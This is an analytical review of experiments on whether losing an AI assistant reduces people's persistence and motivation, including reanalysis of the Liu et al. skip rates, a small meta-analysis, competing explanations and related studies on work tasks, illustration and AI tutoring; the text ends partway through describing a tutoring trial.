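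Of the three problems, the AI group solved about 2.3 on average and the control group about 2.7. For every five people, the AI group skipped one more problem than the control group, compared with one more for every four people in Experiment 1. Cohen's d for skipping is still larger here (0.42 against 0.25) because hardly anyone in the control group skipped, so skipping varied very little between people.

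The groups are small enough to work out roughly what happened to each problem from the published averages, standard deviations and test statistics:

| Test problems | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | about 194 | about 221 |
| Answered wrongly | about 41 | about 25 |
| Skipped | 20 | 3 |
| Total | 255 | 249 |

The same figures imply that only two of the 83 controls skipped any problems, compared with between 11 and 14 of the 85 people in the AI group. At most three of those in the AI group skipped the whole test. Chance would rarely produce such a difference, but with so few people skipping, the size of the effect on persistence is very uncertain.

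The exclusions are a much smaller concern than in Experiment 1. The researchers dropped 18% of the AI group and 14% of the controls, and nobody had the assistant during the pretest. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues check whether the uneven losses matter by removing the two people in the AI group with the lowest test scores, which leaves 83 in each group, and comparing the groups again. The AI group's solve rate rises to 0.78, still below the controls' 0.89 (P = 0.018), and its skip rate falls to 0.06, still above the controls' 0.01 (P = 0.019).

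Removing two more people from the AI group to match the group sizes shows that the result doesn't depend on the one or two people who gave up completely, although those two accounted for roughly a quarter of all the problems their group skipped. It doesn't make the comparison fairer, because randomly assigned groups don't need to be the same size, and the extra removals make the losses from the groups less even.

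### How much of the gap is skipping?

Meyerowitz-Katz, the epidemiologist who called Experiment 1 useless, argues in Health Nerd that "pretty much the entire effect" in Experiment 3 comes from people skipping problems. Among those who answered, he says, there was little difference between the groups. If he is right, the study found that people had stopped trying but found no loss of reading ability.

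The published averages are enough to check this. Since skipped problems count as unsolved, any gap in the solve rate must equal the gap in skips plus the gap in wrong answers. In Experiment 3, the AI group skipped 8% and got 16% wrong, while the controls skipped 1% and got 10% wrong. The table gives the same split for all three experiments, in percentage points:

| | Gap in solve rate | From skips | From wrong answers |
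|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Experiment 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Experiment 3 | 13 | 7 | 6 |

So skipping accounts for about half of the gap in Experiment 3, rather than nearly all of it. Meyerowitz-Katz also thinks the gap in Experiment 2 is "likely due entirely to skipping", but this claim is further off. The gaps in that experiment are so small that rounding matters. Based on the more exact test statistics, skipping accounts for about 2.4 of the 6.6 points, or a little over a third.

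In Experiment 3, the AI group got about 83% of the problems they answered right, compared with 90% for the controls. *Persistence Study Results* adds this measure, which counts only answered problems. The difference isn't negligible, but it is uncertain. A rough 95% interval, adjusted because each person answered up to three problems, runs from about 1 point in the AI group's favour to 16 points against it. Meyerowitz-Katz could fairly have written that Experiment 3 alone is too small to show a loss of accuracy.

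This comparison shares a flaw with the exclusions in Experiment 1, because it depends on what people did after using the AI. If the people who skipped problems were mostly weak readers who would have got them wrong anyway, leaving those problems out makes the AI group look more accurate than it was.

A better argument for Meyerowitz-Katz's position is that the five-second rule probably misses some people who gave up. A blind guess among four options is wrong three times in four. If the AI group guessed blindly on about 20 more problems than the control group, and took longer than five seconds each time, those guesses would explain the whole difference in wrong answers. They would make up fewer than one in ten of the AI group's answers. Liu and colleagues needed response times to apply their rule, so anyone with the full data could test this by raising the cutoff to 20 or 30 seconds. Until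 someone does, half is best read as the share of the gap that clearly comes from skipping, and the share that comes from not trying may be larger.

This doubt applies less to the fraction experiments, where participants had to type a fraction and a random guess would almost never be right. Someone in a hurry had no reason to type a made-up number instead of pressing "skip", except perhaps to look as if they had tried.

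### Combining the three experiments

The effect on skipping was quite different across the three experiments (d = 0.25, 0.10 and 0.42). Liu and colleagues do not combine these results, so the estimates below are not from the paper. They use inverse-variance weighting, a standard method of averaging that gives more weight to more precise results.

The first step is to work out how uncertain each d is. For two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂, the variance of d (the square of its standard error) is approximately

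variance = 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + d² / (2 × (n₁ + n₂))

For skipping in Experiment 3, the variance is 1/85 + 1/83 + 0.42²/336, or about 0.0243. The weight is 1 divided by the variance, which gives 41.

| | AI group | Controls | d for skip rate | Variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 185 | 122 | 0.25 | 0.0137 | 73 |
| Experiment 2 | 308 | 277 | 0.10 | 0.0069 | 146 |
| Experiment 3 | 85 | 83 | 0.42 | 0.0243 | 41 |

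The combined estimate is the weighted average:

(73 × 0.25 + 146 × 0.10 + 41 × 0.42) / (73 + 146 + 41) ≈ 0.19

The standard error of the combined estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight, or 1/√260 ≈ 0.062. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.07 to 0.31.

But averaging doesn't remove the bias from the exclusions in Experiment 1, so the better estimate uses only the other two:

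(146 × 0.10 + 41 × 0.42) / (146 + 41) ≈ 0.17

The interval is now 0.03 to 0.31. The same steps for solve rates, with d at −0.42, −0.19 and −0.42, complete the picture:

| Combined d (95% interval) | All three experiments | Experiments 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|
| Skip rate | 0.19 (0.07 to 0.31) | 0.17 (0.03 to 0.31) |
| Solve rate | −0.29 (−0.41 to −0.17) | −0.24 (−0.38 to −0.10) |

Even without Experiment 1, the data favour some increase in skipping after AI use, though the interval only just excludes zero. The evidence for a fall in the solve rate is stronger.

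### Is it one effect or two?

This method assumes that the experiments measure the same true effect and that their results differ only by chance. That is doubtful for skipping, because if the true effects were equal, a difference as large as the one between 0.10 and 0.42 would occur by chance only about 7 times in 100. AI help may affect persistence more in reading than in fractions, or the d for reading may be large mainly because so few control participants skipped.

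A random-effects model is more cautious because it allows the true effect to vary between tasks and adds that variation to the uncertainty. For skipping in Experiments 2 and 3, it gives a combined d of 0.23 with an interval from −0.08 to 0.54, which includes zero. For the solve rate, it gives −0.27 with an interval from −0.48 to −0.05, which excludes zero. Two experiments are far too few to estimate how much an effect varies between tasks, so these intervals are rough too.

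The first method estimates the AI condition's average effect on the people in these two experiments, who probably did skip more because of it. The second estimates the effect to expect on a new task, such as writing an essay or fixing a computer program, and there the data are compatible with no effect on persistence at all. On their website, Liu and colleagues nonetheless describe the effects as "a general consequence of AI-assisted problem solving, not specific to any particular task". They tested two kinds of task, and once the comparison was fair, the increase in skipping was clear in only one of them.

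Much of the combined estimate also depends on a few people. Experiment 3 has 22% of the weight in the two-experiment average for skipping but contributes more than half of the combined d, because its own d is much larger. With the result from the appendix check, which leaves out the two lowest scorers, the combined d falls to about 0.16 and the lower end of the interval to about 0.02.

### What the combined figures mean for a typical person

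A d of 0.17 is slightly below what researchers conventionally call a small effect. Weighting the raw differences in Experiments 2 and 3 the same way gives about one extra skipped problem for every ten people, who each had three problems to do, and about one fewer correct answer for every four people.

The typical participant skipped nothing, with or without the AI. In Experiment 3, at least 71 of the 85 people in the AI group attempted every test problem. Rounding makes the count less exact for Experiment 2, but at least four in five people in its AI group did the same. The average skip rate was higher among people who had just lost the AI because a somewhat larger minority of them skipped problems. The higher skip rate therefore doesn't reflect a small drop in persistence across the whole group. Some people may have tried less hard before typing an answer, but neither the skip rate nor the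 solve rate can separate that from not knowing how to do the problem.

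## Why did people skip more? The competing explanations

Liu and colleagues propose two reasons why people might give up sooner after losing an AI assistant. Their critics have suggested others, and the design of the experiments doesn't rule out a few more. The reason matters because someone who skips a problem out of annoyance will probably be fine the next day, but someone who skips it because she never practised will still be stuck.

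### Shifted expectations and poor self-knowledge

The first mechanism Liu and colleagues proposed is that AI changes how long people think a task should take. For example, a woman types "answer?" for each of twelve fraction problems and gets every solution in seconds, so a few seconds starts to seem normal. When the assistant is gone, the next problem would take her two minutes with pen and paper. It is no harder than it would have been that morning, but it feels slow and tiring, so she skips it.

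Liu and colleagues compare this to hedonic adaptation, in which people get used to an improvement and start to treat it as the baseline. A commuter who switches from the bus to a car soon stops enjoying the shorter trip, but notices how slow the bus is when the car breaks down. The researchers also expect the process to reinforce itself, because each time someone hands a task to AI, unaided work feels a little worse by comparison, which makes handing over the next task more attractive.

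Their second mechanism is that people who use AI learn less about their own abilities. Someone who struggles with (3/4 − 1/2) × (2/3 + 1/4) and eventually gets 11/48 learns how to do it and that she can. Someone who copies 11/48 from a chat panel learns neither, so when she later has to work alone, she has less reason to think that trying will succeed.

Liu and colleagues did not measure either mechanism. They didn't ask participants how long a problem should take, how hard the test felt, or how many problems they expected to solve. They suggest both mechanisms as possible explanations in the paper's conclusion.

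Some other research fits the first idea. Yu and colleagues found that people who had done their first two tasks with AI were more likely to use it again on later ones. People in their experiments expected AI to save them about 56 seconds on a simple task, but it saved about 8. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) raises a similar possibility, that a task feels longer once AI help is gone. But neither paper shows that people's expectations changed within ten minutes, and wanting to use AI again doesn't mean that people will give up without it. Many people in the Liu study's control group presumably used chatbots in daily life too, so their expectations may have shifted before the study began.

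In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) asked some of the missing questions in a similar experiment on fractions. It had 704 participants in five groups, and the relevant two are the group that practised alone and the group that had an AI assistant with no further intervention. After the practice, participants predicted how many of six test problems they would solve without AI. They also rated the mental effort of the practice and of the test on a nine-point scale. The expected scores in this table are calculated from the published averages.

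| | No AI (146 people) | AI assistant (137 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort during practice | 7.63 | 7.55 |
| Effort during the test | 7.57 | 7.77 |
| Problems people expected to solve, out of 6 | about 3.0 | about 3.2 |
| Problems they solved, out of 6 | about 3.9 | about 3.7 |

If AI help made later work feel harder, the AI group should have rated the test as more effortful. They did, but by only 0.20 points, with a 95% interval from 0.28 points lower to 0.68 points higher. The second mechanism has even less support. It implies that people who had used AI would be too pessimistic about their own ability, or at least worse at judging it. Both groups underestimated themselves, the AI group slightly less so. Maier and colleagues found no significant differences between their groups in how far off people's predictions were, or in how well their confidence tracked which of their answers were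 right.

This is a weak test of the first mechanism, though. The assistant gave full solutions only when people explicitly asked for them, and fewer than 40% of the AI group ever did, so most people had little chance to get used to instant answers. The practice also felt about as demanding with the assistant as without it.

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, measured mental load without relying on people's impressions. Twenty computing students each read six pieces of Java code, three of them with help from Google's Gemini, and answered questions about each piece without AI. Throughout, a small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed every few seconds, and the student pressed a button each time. Slower presses indicate that the main task is taking more attention. During the quizzes, students pressed the button about 7% more slowly if they had read the code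 with Gemini (P = 0.007), but they did not rate the work as more demanding.

The more likely explanation is that some students knew the code less well. Several told White and colleagues that they had skimmed it or read Gemini's explanation instead, which would have left them more to work out during the quiz. The result doesn't clearly support the first mechanism, which requires the work to *feel* harder.

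### The controls had more practice

Lack of practice could explain the Liu study's results too. The controls had worked through eleven or twelve fraction problems themselves and saw the correct solution whenever they got one wrong. Someone who has become quicker at fractions has less reason to skip one. Liu's comment to Live Science that people who avoid the struggle may "develop less robust independent capability" fits this explanation because it is about skill.

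In both fraction experiments, the learning phase also included the first test problem and at least part of the second, which gave the controls a further advantage. The overlap was slightly smaller in Experiment 2, where the learning phase no longer included 3/4 − 1/2.

Practice explains why the AI group also got more of their attempted problems wrong, which a pure loss of motivation doesn't. It also fits the result from Maier and colleagues, who used new numbers throughout their test and found similar scores in the two groups. But they also changed how the assistant worked, so the new numbers may not be why the scores were similar.

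The reading experiment is the main difficulty for this explanation. It had the clearest difference in skipping, even though none of its test questions repeated an earlier one and an adult's reading hardly improves over five questions. The controls may have become more familiar with the format, but that alone seems unlikely to explain why they had 3 skips and the AI group had 20. Some of those skips may also have been answers given in under five seconds, which is too little time to read the text and find it too difficult.

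If practice is the reason, the gap should disappear on a type of problem that neither group has practised, such as percentages after a session on fractions. On the practised type, it should outlast a break. Knowledge at Wharton reports that in the experiment on learning chess, the gap was still there weeks after training ended. But that gap was in how well people played, so it isn't evidence about whether they gave up.

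### Annoyance at losing a useful tool

People may skip more simply because they lost something they liked. Meyerowitz-Katz makes this argument in Health Nerd, using calculators as an example. If one group had calculators and the other didn't, and you took them away near the end, you would probably see "a dip in effort", but few people would conclude that calculators damage the mind.

In Experiments 2 and 3, a panel also disappeared from the controls' screens, but they lost less than the AI group did. Their panel held only worked examples or reading tips, while the AI could finish every problem for its users.

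The people who relied on the assistant most also skipped most. In Experiment 2, those who mainly asked for answers skipped 13% of the test problems, compared with 5% for those who asked for hints and 7% for the controls. The difference between the answer group and the controls is significant (P = 0.033), but falls just short (P = 0.051) when each person's skipping is measured against their own pretest. Annoyance, shifted expectations or a lack of practice would each produce this pattern. It would also appear if less motivated people were more likely to ask for answers in the first place.

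The AI group had read in the instructions that they would not always have ChatGPT, so losing it should not have been a complete surprise, which is one point against annoyance as an explanation. Boredom could have a similar effect, and other researchers have measured it in experiments on work tasks.

If annoyance caused the extra skipping, the effect should be greatest on the first test problem and smaller by the third, because annoyance usually fades. A break before the test should also remove most of it. Liu and colleagues already have skip rates for each problem, so they could check the first prediction without a new experiment, but with so few skips they could detect only a sharp decline.

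A calculator group would show whether the effect is specific to AI. But if people who lost a calculator skipped just as much, that wouldn't prove annoyance was the cause, because a calculator also gives quick answers and could shift people's expectations in the way Liu and colleagues describe.

### Nothing to lose by skipping

Since the fee was fixed, skipping made sense for anyone who mainly wanted the money. The pay works out at roughly 20 to 26 cents a minute, and a participant who finished early could move on to another paid study.

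Low stakes can't explain the result alone, because the control group faced the same stakes and skipped less. They can only magnify some other difference between the groups. If fractions seem slightly more tedious to people who have just lost an AI assistant, that may be enough to make them skip when there is no penalty for skipping, but not when there is one.

Paying participants for each correct test answer would show how much the stakes matter. If payment removed the difference in skipping but the AI group still got more answers wrong, that would suggest they had been unwilling to try before and were also less able. If they kept skipping more when it cost them money, the loss of persistence would be more worrying, because it would probably carry over to exams and jobs.

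Maier and colleagues tested a different kind of reward. In some groups, people earned fewer points for a correct practice answer the more help they asked the assistant for. This did not significantly reduce requests for full answers, and it didn't improve scores on the unaided test. But the points were worth no money and were meant to change how people used the AI during practice, so the result is little evidence of what people would do if skipping a test problem cost them 50 cents.

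### Were the controls using ChatGPT as well?

Meyerowitz-Katz also suggests that "most of the people in the study were using AI". On this account, the study compared people who had lost an assistant with people who still had one. The control group could have kept ChatGPT open in another window from the start, whatever the instructions said. The AI group had no need to, and when their panel disappeared, some may have pressed "skip" because they couldn't be bothered to open a new window.

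The scores make it unlikely that most controls were using a chatbot in the fraction experiments. GPT-5 would have solved every problem, yet the controls did clearly worse than the AI group during the learning phase, and in Experiment 2 they failed to solve 23% of the test problems. Liu and colleagues also rejected decimal answers to discourage calculator use, and only 0.14% of all responses were decimals. That low rate doesn't rule out chatbot use, because chatbots can give answers as fractions, such as 11/20.

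The scores are less helpful in the reading experiment because, as Meyerowitz-Katz points out, the two groups did about equally well during the learning phase. That could mean that many people in the control group secretly had help, or just that the questions were easy.

A rough calculation shows how much cheating the explanation needs. Suppose that the cheats were a random selection of the controls and solved everything, and that the honest controls would have done no better than the AI group. Then cheating by about a fifth of the controls would produce the whole gap in solve rates in Experiment 2:

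(0.77 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.21

By the same calculation, more than half of the controls in Experiment 3 would have had to cheat, which is a lot to assume. But the cheats were probably not a random selection. If the people who used ChatGPT were the ones who would otherwise have skipped, about one control in eight cheating would be enough to explain the difference in skipping, which is not far-fetched.

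Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that checked about 4,800 responses from twelve survey companies and found that fewer than 1% contained text that a human probably hadn't written. At a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, about 16% of 400 responses did. Prolific, which Liu and colleagues used to recruit their participants, funded this study and built the detection tool, and two of its employees are co-authors. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth who had earlier shown that chatbots could complete surveys undetected, declined to join the project. He pointed to Prolific's financial stake and noted that outsiders cannot test the tool.

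Even if the figure is right, the researchers were looking for chatbots that fill in surveys in place of people. They would have missed a real person who reads "11/20" off a second window and types it in, because that leaves no text to detect. Maier and colleagues, who also used Prolific, asked participants at the end whether their data should be used and excluded only 11 of the 715 who finished. But someone willing to cheat may also be willing to lie about it.

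The usual extra conditions wouldn't settle this, because participants could use a chatbot for any type of problem on any day, and paying them for correct answers would make cheating more tempting. Researchers could instead run the experiment in a supervised room. It would be easier to record when participants leave the study's browser tab, although that would miss anyone using a chatbot on their phone.

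### Conditioning and withdrawal

flyingpenguin's *Skinner’s AI*, a blog post named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, treats the study as an experiment in conditioning. In conditioning, an animal or person learns to repeat an action because a reward follows it. When the rewards stop, the action dies away, which psychologists call extinction. Here the action is typing "answer?" and the reward is a correct solution. The blogger argues that Liu and colleagues delivered this reward reliably for ten minutes, cut it off, and mistook the resulting withdrawal for a loss of ability.

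The blogger is inconsistent about the kind of conditioning involved, describing the rewards as "variable" at one point and as having "one hundred percent reliability" at another. The second description is closer to what happened. The difference matters because people and animals rewarded every time usually stop sooner once the rewards end than those rewarded unpredictably.

The argument has a bigger gap. Participants were rewarded for asking the assistant, so extinction predicts that they would stop asking, but it doesn't directly predict that they would stop doing fractions. To explain that, the blogger needs a further step, such as frustration at the missing reward or a sense that unaided work now takes too much effort. Frustration is the annoyance explanation again, and the blogger explicitly accepts Liu and colleagues' idea about shifted expectations as a description of how dependence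 forms.

The explanations disagree about what the test measured. If the extra skipping is a withdrawal effect, it occurs in the minutes after the assistant is removed and is little evidence of what a person can do the following week. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately and acknowledge that they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days. The blogger's evidence that ability was intact is weaker because it rests on similar pretest scores among people who used the AI in different ways, and the pretest's three easy problems could not have revealed much.

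### Experiments that could tell them apart

The most informative additions to the experiment would be a delay and a new type of problem. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the difference in skipping between the AI group and the controls. It leaves out low stakes because they would only magnify a difference caused by something else.

| Explanation | Test the next day | Test on a new type of problem |
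|---|---|---|
| Shifted expectations | shrinks | remains |
| Annoyance | disappears | remains |
| Withdrawal | disappears | remains |
| Less practice | remains | disappears |
| Poor self-knowledge | remains | shrinks or disappears |
| Controls secretly using AI | remains | remains |

The entries for new problems assume that expectations and bad moods carry over from fractions to, say, percentages, while skill and confidence mostly don't.

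These two changes wouldn't separate shifted expectations from annoyance or withdrawal, but a deliberately slow assistant might. If it took two minutes to give each correct answer, people would still be sorry to lose it, but they would have no reason to expect quick solutions. If they then skipped as often as people who had lost a fast assistant, that would be evidence against shifted expectations, Liu and colleagues' first mechanism. Researchers could separate practice from self-knowledge more simply, by asking people before the test how many problems they expect to solve, as Maier and colleagues did.

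Testing whether the effect disappears overnight would require a large sample, because the combined effect on skipping in Experiments 2 and 3 was small (d = 0.17). To have an 80% chance of showing that an effect of that size disappears, researchers would need about 4,360 people (1,090 in each of four groups), more than three times as many as Liu and colleagues recruited for all three experiments. Some people would also not return the next day. If the AI group had become less willing to make an effort, more of them might drop out, and the comparison would have the same problem with uneven dropout as Experiment 1.

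## Experiments on work tasks: interest, boredom and effort

Boredom could explain some of the skipping in the Liu study, but Liu and colleagues didn't ask participants how they felt. A team at Zhejiang University in China had already asked people this in research on office tasks. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 participants in total.

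Participants did two tasks in a row, such as writing a Facebook post, drafting an email or reviewing a subordinate's performance. Some did the first task with ChatGPT and the second alone, while others did both alone. The last experiment added a group that worked alone first and then with AI, and a group that used AI both times. *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring?* (Gülen, 2025) reports that participants rated their sense of control, motivation and boredom after each task. Independent judges scored the work.

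AI help improved people's work on the first task. Their performance reviews were longer and more analytical, for example, and their emails were warmer. When they moved to a second task without AI, they did no better than people who had never had it, and in some cases slightly worse. They felt more in control than they had with the AI, but also less interested and more bored.

### What the 11% and 20% measure

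*Research: Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated* (2025), the researchers' article in Harvard Business Review, reports that people's intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by an average of 20% when they moved from the AI task to the solo task. As the article words it, these are changes from people's own earlier ratings, not differences from a control group. People who worked alone throughout stayed "relatively steady", so tiredness probably doesn't explain the changes.

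Percentage changes in ratings are hard to interpret because they depend on the starting rating and on how the scale is numbered. If people's interest drops from 5.0 to 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7 after the switch, that is a fall of 11%. If their boredom rises from 2.0 to 2.4, that is an increase of 20%, even though boredom moved by fewer points, because it started lower. Numbering the same scale from 0 to 6 would change the two figures to 14% and 40%. Readers also can't convert the percentages into Cohen's d without knowing how widely the ratings varied.

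*AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025), Fortune's report on the research, carried the headline claim that AI "makes employees bored with their jobs", but the participants had rated single tasks in an online experiment, not their jobs.

The 11% and 20% figures also don't compare the two groups' ratings of the second task, so they can't show that AI left people less interested than they would otherwise have been. If using ChatGPT made the first task unusually enjoyable, a steep fall afterwards could simply bring people back to normal. For example, the AI group's interest might fall from 5.0 to 4.45 while the control group's stays at 4.45, and both groups would then find the second task equally interesting.

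In a similar experiment, Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin and two colleagues gave about 270 professionals two writing tasks. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* reports that people who copied and pasted AI text in the first task rated their enjoyment and satisfaction with the result up to 29% higher than people who wrote without AI. Everyone then did the second task without AI, and the ratings of those who had copied AI text dropped sharply. Their satisfaction with the result ended 21% below that of people who had written without AI both times.

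The copiers were also about 10% less confident in their ability to do the work without AI, and the difference persisted after the second task. This gives some support to Liu and colleagues' idea that people who rely on AI have less reason to believe in their own ability. Maier and colleagues found no such effect on people's predictions of their scores, but most people in their AI group never asked for a full solution.

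### Why interest might fall

Wu and colleagues' explanation is that AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often what makes it stimulating. This explains why people might find the AI-assisted task dull, but going back to unaided work should then be a relief and raise their interest.

A loss of control doesn't explain the fall in interest either. Psychologists generally expect people to enjoy work more when they feel in charge of it, and using the AI did reduce that feeling. But people regained it on the second task, which is when their interest dropped.

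The contrast between the tasks is probably the better explanation. Someone who has just produced a polished email with little effort may find the next piece of writing slow, and may judge the result against what ChatGPT would have written. The copiers' ratings fit this explanation well, and it is close to Liu and colleagues' idea of shifted expectations. The drop in interest also came on a different task from the one people had done with AI, which a lack of practice at one kind of problem would not easily explain.

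But contrast can't fully explain the loss of motivation, because Gülen reports that motivation also fell when people went from working alone to working with AI. If AI simply made work more pleasant, their interest should have risen.

Whether AI makes work more or less enjoyable may depend on the task. Mei, Brewis and colleagues (*If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?*) gave 225 university students a creative writing task and found that AI improved their performance but made the experience worse. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked 201 Americans to recall one creative work they had made alone and one made with AI. Participants rated their intrinsic motivation at 4.93 out of 7 for the solo work and 4.08 for the AI-assisted work. In a second study of 250 people in Britain, the gap was smaller, at 4.81 against 4.21.

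Carson and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about cause because participants chose when to use AI, and they may have used it for projects they cared less about. The questions were about reasons for making the work, such as learning new things or expressing oneself, which is not quite the same as finding a task interesting.

### Feeling bored and giving up

Wu and colleagues asked people to rate how they felt, whereas the Liu study measured behavior through its skip rate. In the office tasks, average interest fell without a clear fall in the quality of the work. These averages don't show whether the people who lost the most interest also did the worst work. Even if they did, boredom might not be the cause, since people who struggle to write emails may enjoy writing them less.

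The copy-and-paste experiment has the same limit. Yin told Penn State that the early burst of enjoyment "makes an employee reluctant to do the task manually". All participants had to do the second task manually, however, so the experiment could measure how they felt about it but not whether they would have avoided it.

Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, measured a feeling and a behaviour in the same 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Everyone judged the same three slogans encouraging the public to drink more water, but the researchers told some participants that an AI system had written them and others that a human professional had. At the end, participants could offer a slogan of their own.

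The AI label reduced how meaningful people found the task by 0.07 standard deviations. It also made them 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer a slogan, a 13% fall from an average of about 26%. Nikolova and colleagues call the effect on meaning small and the effect on effort "sizeable", but the two are almost equal when both are measured in standard deviations. If 26% of people offer a slogan, the standard deviation is √(0.26 × 0.74), or about 0.44, so a fall of 3.4 percentage points is about 0.08 standard deviations.

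The effect on effort came mostly from the Dutch participants. Nikolova and colleagues also cite an experiment by Abel and Johnson in which an AI label *increased* effort on a later reading task. None of the participants in the slogan experiment used AI. They may have made less effort because they enjoyed the task slightly less, or because they thought a campaign with an AI system for writing slogans didn't need theirs. In the second case, their effort would have fallen without any loss of interest.

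### Illustrators who stopped early

An experiment on drawing shows how AI can change what extra effort is worth. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) asked 219 artists in China to illustrate two passages from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. Everyone drew the first picture without AI. For the second, 168 of them could use Tiamat, a program that makes images from written descriptions, while a randomly chosen control group of 51 again worked without AI. About a fifth of those offered the tool didn't use it.

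Chen and colleagues call the participants professional illustrators, but their average age was about 23, and only about a quarter had ever worked full-time in art or design.

The artists recorded their work on video, and the researchers took a snapshot every 15 minutes. Experts then scored the snapshots and finished pictures from 0 to 100, without knowing who had used AI. The average picture reached 53 points in 15 minutes with AI and in an hour without it. But by 60 minutes, further work with AI brought no measurable improvement, while pictures made without it kept improving until about two hours. Among artists who worked the full 150 minutes, the difference in quality was no longer statistically significant.

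Access to AI reduced working time by 24 minutes on average. Most artists without AI worked close to the time limit, while many with it stopped after about an hour. Average quality was 0.15 standard deviations higher with AI, but the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.25).

Chen and colleagues emphasise that 36% of the artists with access to AI made a second picture that was worse than their first, and that most of these artists had also spent less time on it. But the 36% doesn't measure how many artists AI harmed, because an artist's drawings vary in quality anyway. If AI had no effect, and the artists neither improved with practice nor got tired, about half would score lower the second time.

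### Working less without losing motivation

Chen and colleagues use "motivation" to mean the reward from further effort, which they infer from the slope of the quality curve. They report no ratings of interest or enjoyment. *Artists' Dilemma* (2026), an article in their university's *HKU Bulletin*, describes stopping early as "a rational trade-off".

For example, a hypothetical artist will draw for another half hour only if doing so improves the picture by at least 5 points, whether or not she uses AI.

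| Minutes worked | Quality without AI | Gain in last 30 minutes | Quality with AI | Gain in last 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 | 25 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 | 45 | 20 | 68 | 8 |
| 90 | 60 | 15 | 72 | 4 |
| 120 | 70 | 10 | 75 | 3 |
| 150 | 76 | 6 | 77 | 2 |

Without AI, she works for all 150 minutes and finishes with a score of 76. With AI, she stops after 60 minutes, because the next half hour would add only 4 points, and finishes with 68. The AI makes her picture better for any given amount of working time, but she stops so much earlier that her final picture is worse. She cares about quality and dislikes effort as much as before.

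Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, put the same idea into an economic model. A person chooses an amount of effort, e. The contribution of her skill s and the AI's help a is h(s, a), and the value of the result is p(e + h), where each addition to e + h is worth less than the one before. Each unit of effort costs her γ (gamma), so she chooses e to maximise

p(e + h(s, a)) − γe

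She stops working when the value added by one more unit of effort, p′(e + h), falls to γ, the burden of that unit. If AI adds the equivalent of two hours' work to h, she stops two hours sooner, with a result of the same value. If the help alone takes her past that point, she makes no effort, and the result is better than before. A loss of intrinsic motivation would instead raise γ, because the same effort would feel more burdensome.

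Chen and colleagues argue that their artists followed the same stopping rule with and without AI. In both cases, artists were about 3 percentage points more likely to stop when their improvement over the previous 15 minutes was 10 points lower. But the regression results in their appendix suggest the rule may have changed in another way. After 15 minutes with no improvement, artists in the AI group had about a 17% chance of stopping, compared with 10% during their first picture. The control group's chance rose only from 11% to 12%.

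So artists with AI may have been more willing to stop even when their recent progress was the same. They may have lost interest, been satisfied with what they had, or seen that further work would achieve little. The difference could also be chance, since the rise in the AI group was about 5 percentage points larger than the rise in the control group, with a rough 95% interval from −5 to 16. Asking the artists how interested they were, and how much they expected another half hour to improve the picture, would help separate these explanations.

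Unlike the Liu study, this experiment rewarded good work. The artists received 100 yuan for taking part and competed for eight prizes per task, worth 2,000 to 10,000 yuan each. Many still stopped early, but with so few prizes, an artist who didn't expect to win had little to gain by working longer.

Bonuses can also change how people use AI. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 200 people write short stories, with bonuses for either originality or technical quality. People with AI wrote for an average of 18.6 minutes, slightly less than the 20.6 minutes for people without it. Jo and Raghavan suggest that the bonuses may have discouraged people from using AI to save time, but the experiment had no group without bonuses for comparison. In this experiment and a larger one on product pitches, people copied less of the AI's text when the bonus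 was for originality.

All of this concerns effort while AI is available. The Liu study measured skipping after participants lost access to the assistant, when it could no longer do part of the work. If participants valued a correct answer as much as before and disliked effort no more, they would have a reason to skip extra problems only if each one took more work, for instance because they had practised less. Aouad and colleagues include a similar long-term effect in a fuller version of their model, in which people build skill through effort. In that version, more help from AI leads to less effort and less skill, and under some conditions people lose so much skill that they eventually produce less, even with AI still available.

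## Answers or hints: trials that varied the kind of help

Participants in the second Liu experiment chose how to use the AI, so the experiment could not show whether asking for hints is safe. Liu and colleagues call it "an important open question" whether a Socratic AI, which asks guiding questions instead of giving answers, would avoid the loss of persistence.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested a tutor of roughly this kind with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the results in 2025.

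### A plain chatbot and a tutor

The trial ran in about fifty mathematics classes in the autumn of 2023, with four 90-minute sessions per class. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised and took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem tested the same idea as a practice problem. The school had already placed students in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their textbook and notes, some also had a plain chatbot, and some had a tutoring version of it.

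Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and looked the same on screen. Only their hidden instructions differed, and the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, prints an example of each. The plain chatbot was told to help with the problem and follow the student's requests. The tutor was told to ask for the student's own work first, then give as little help as possible, at most the next step and never the full solution. Teachers also supplied the tutor with the correct solution to every problem and a list of common mistakes.

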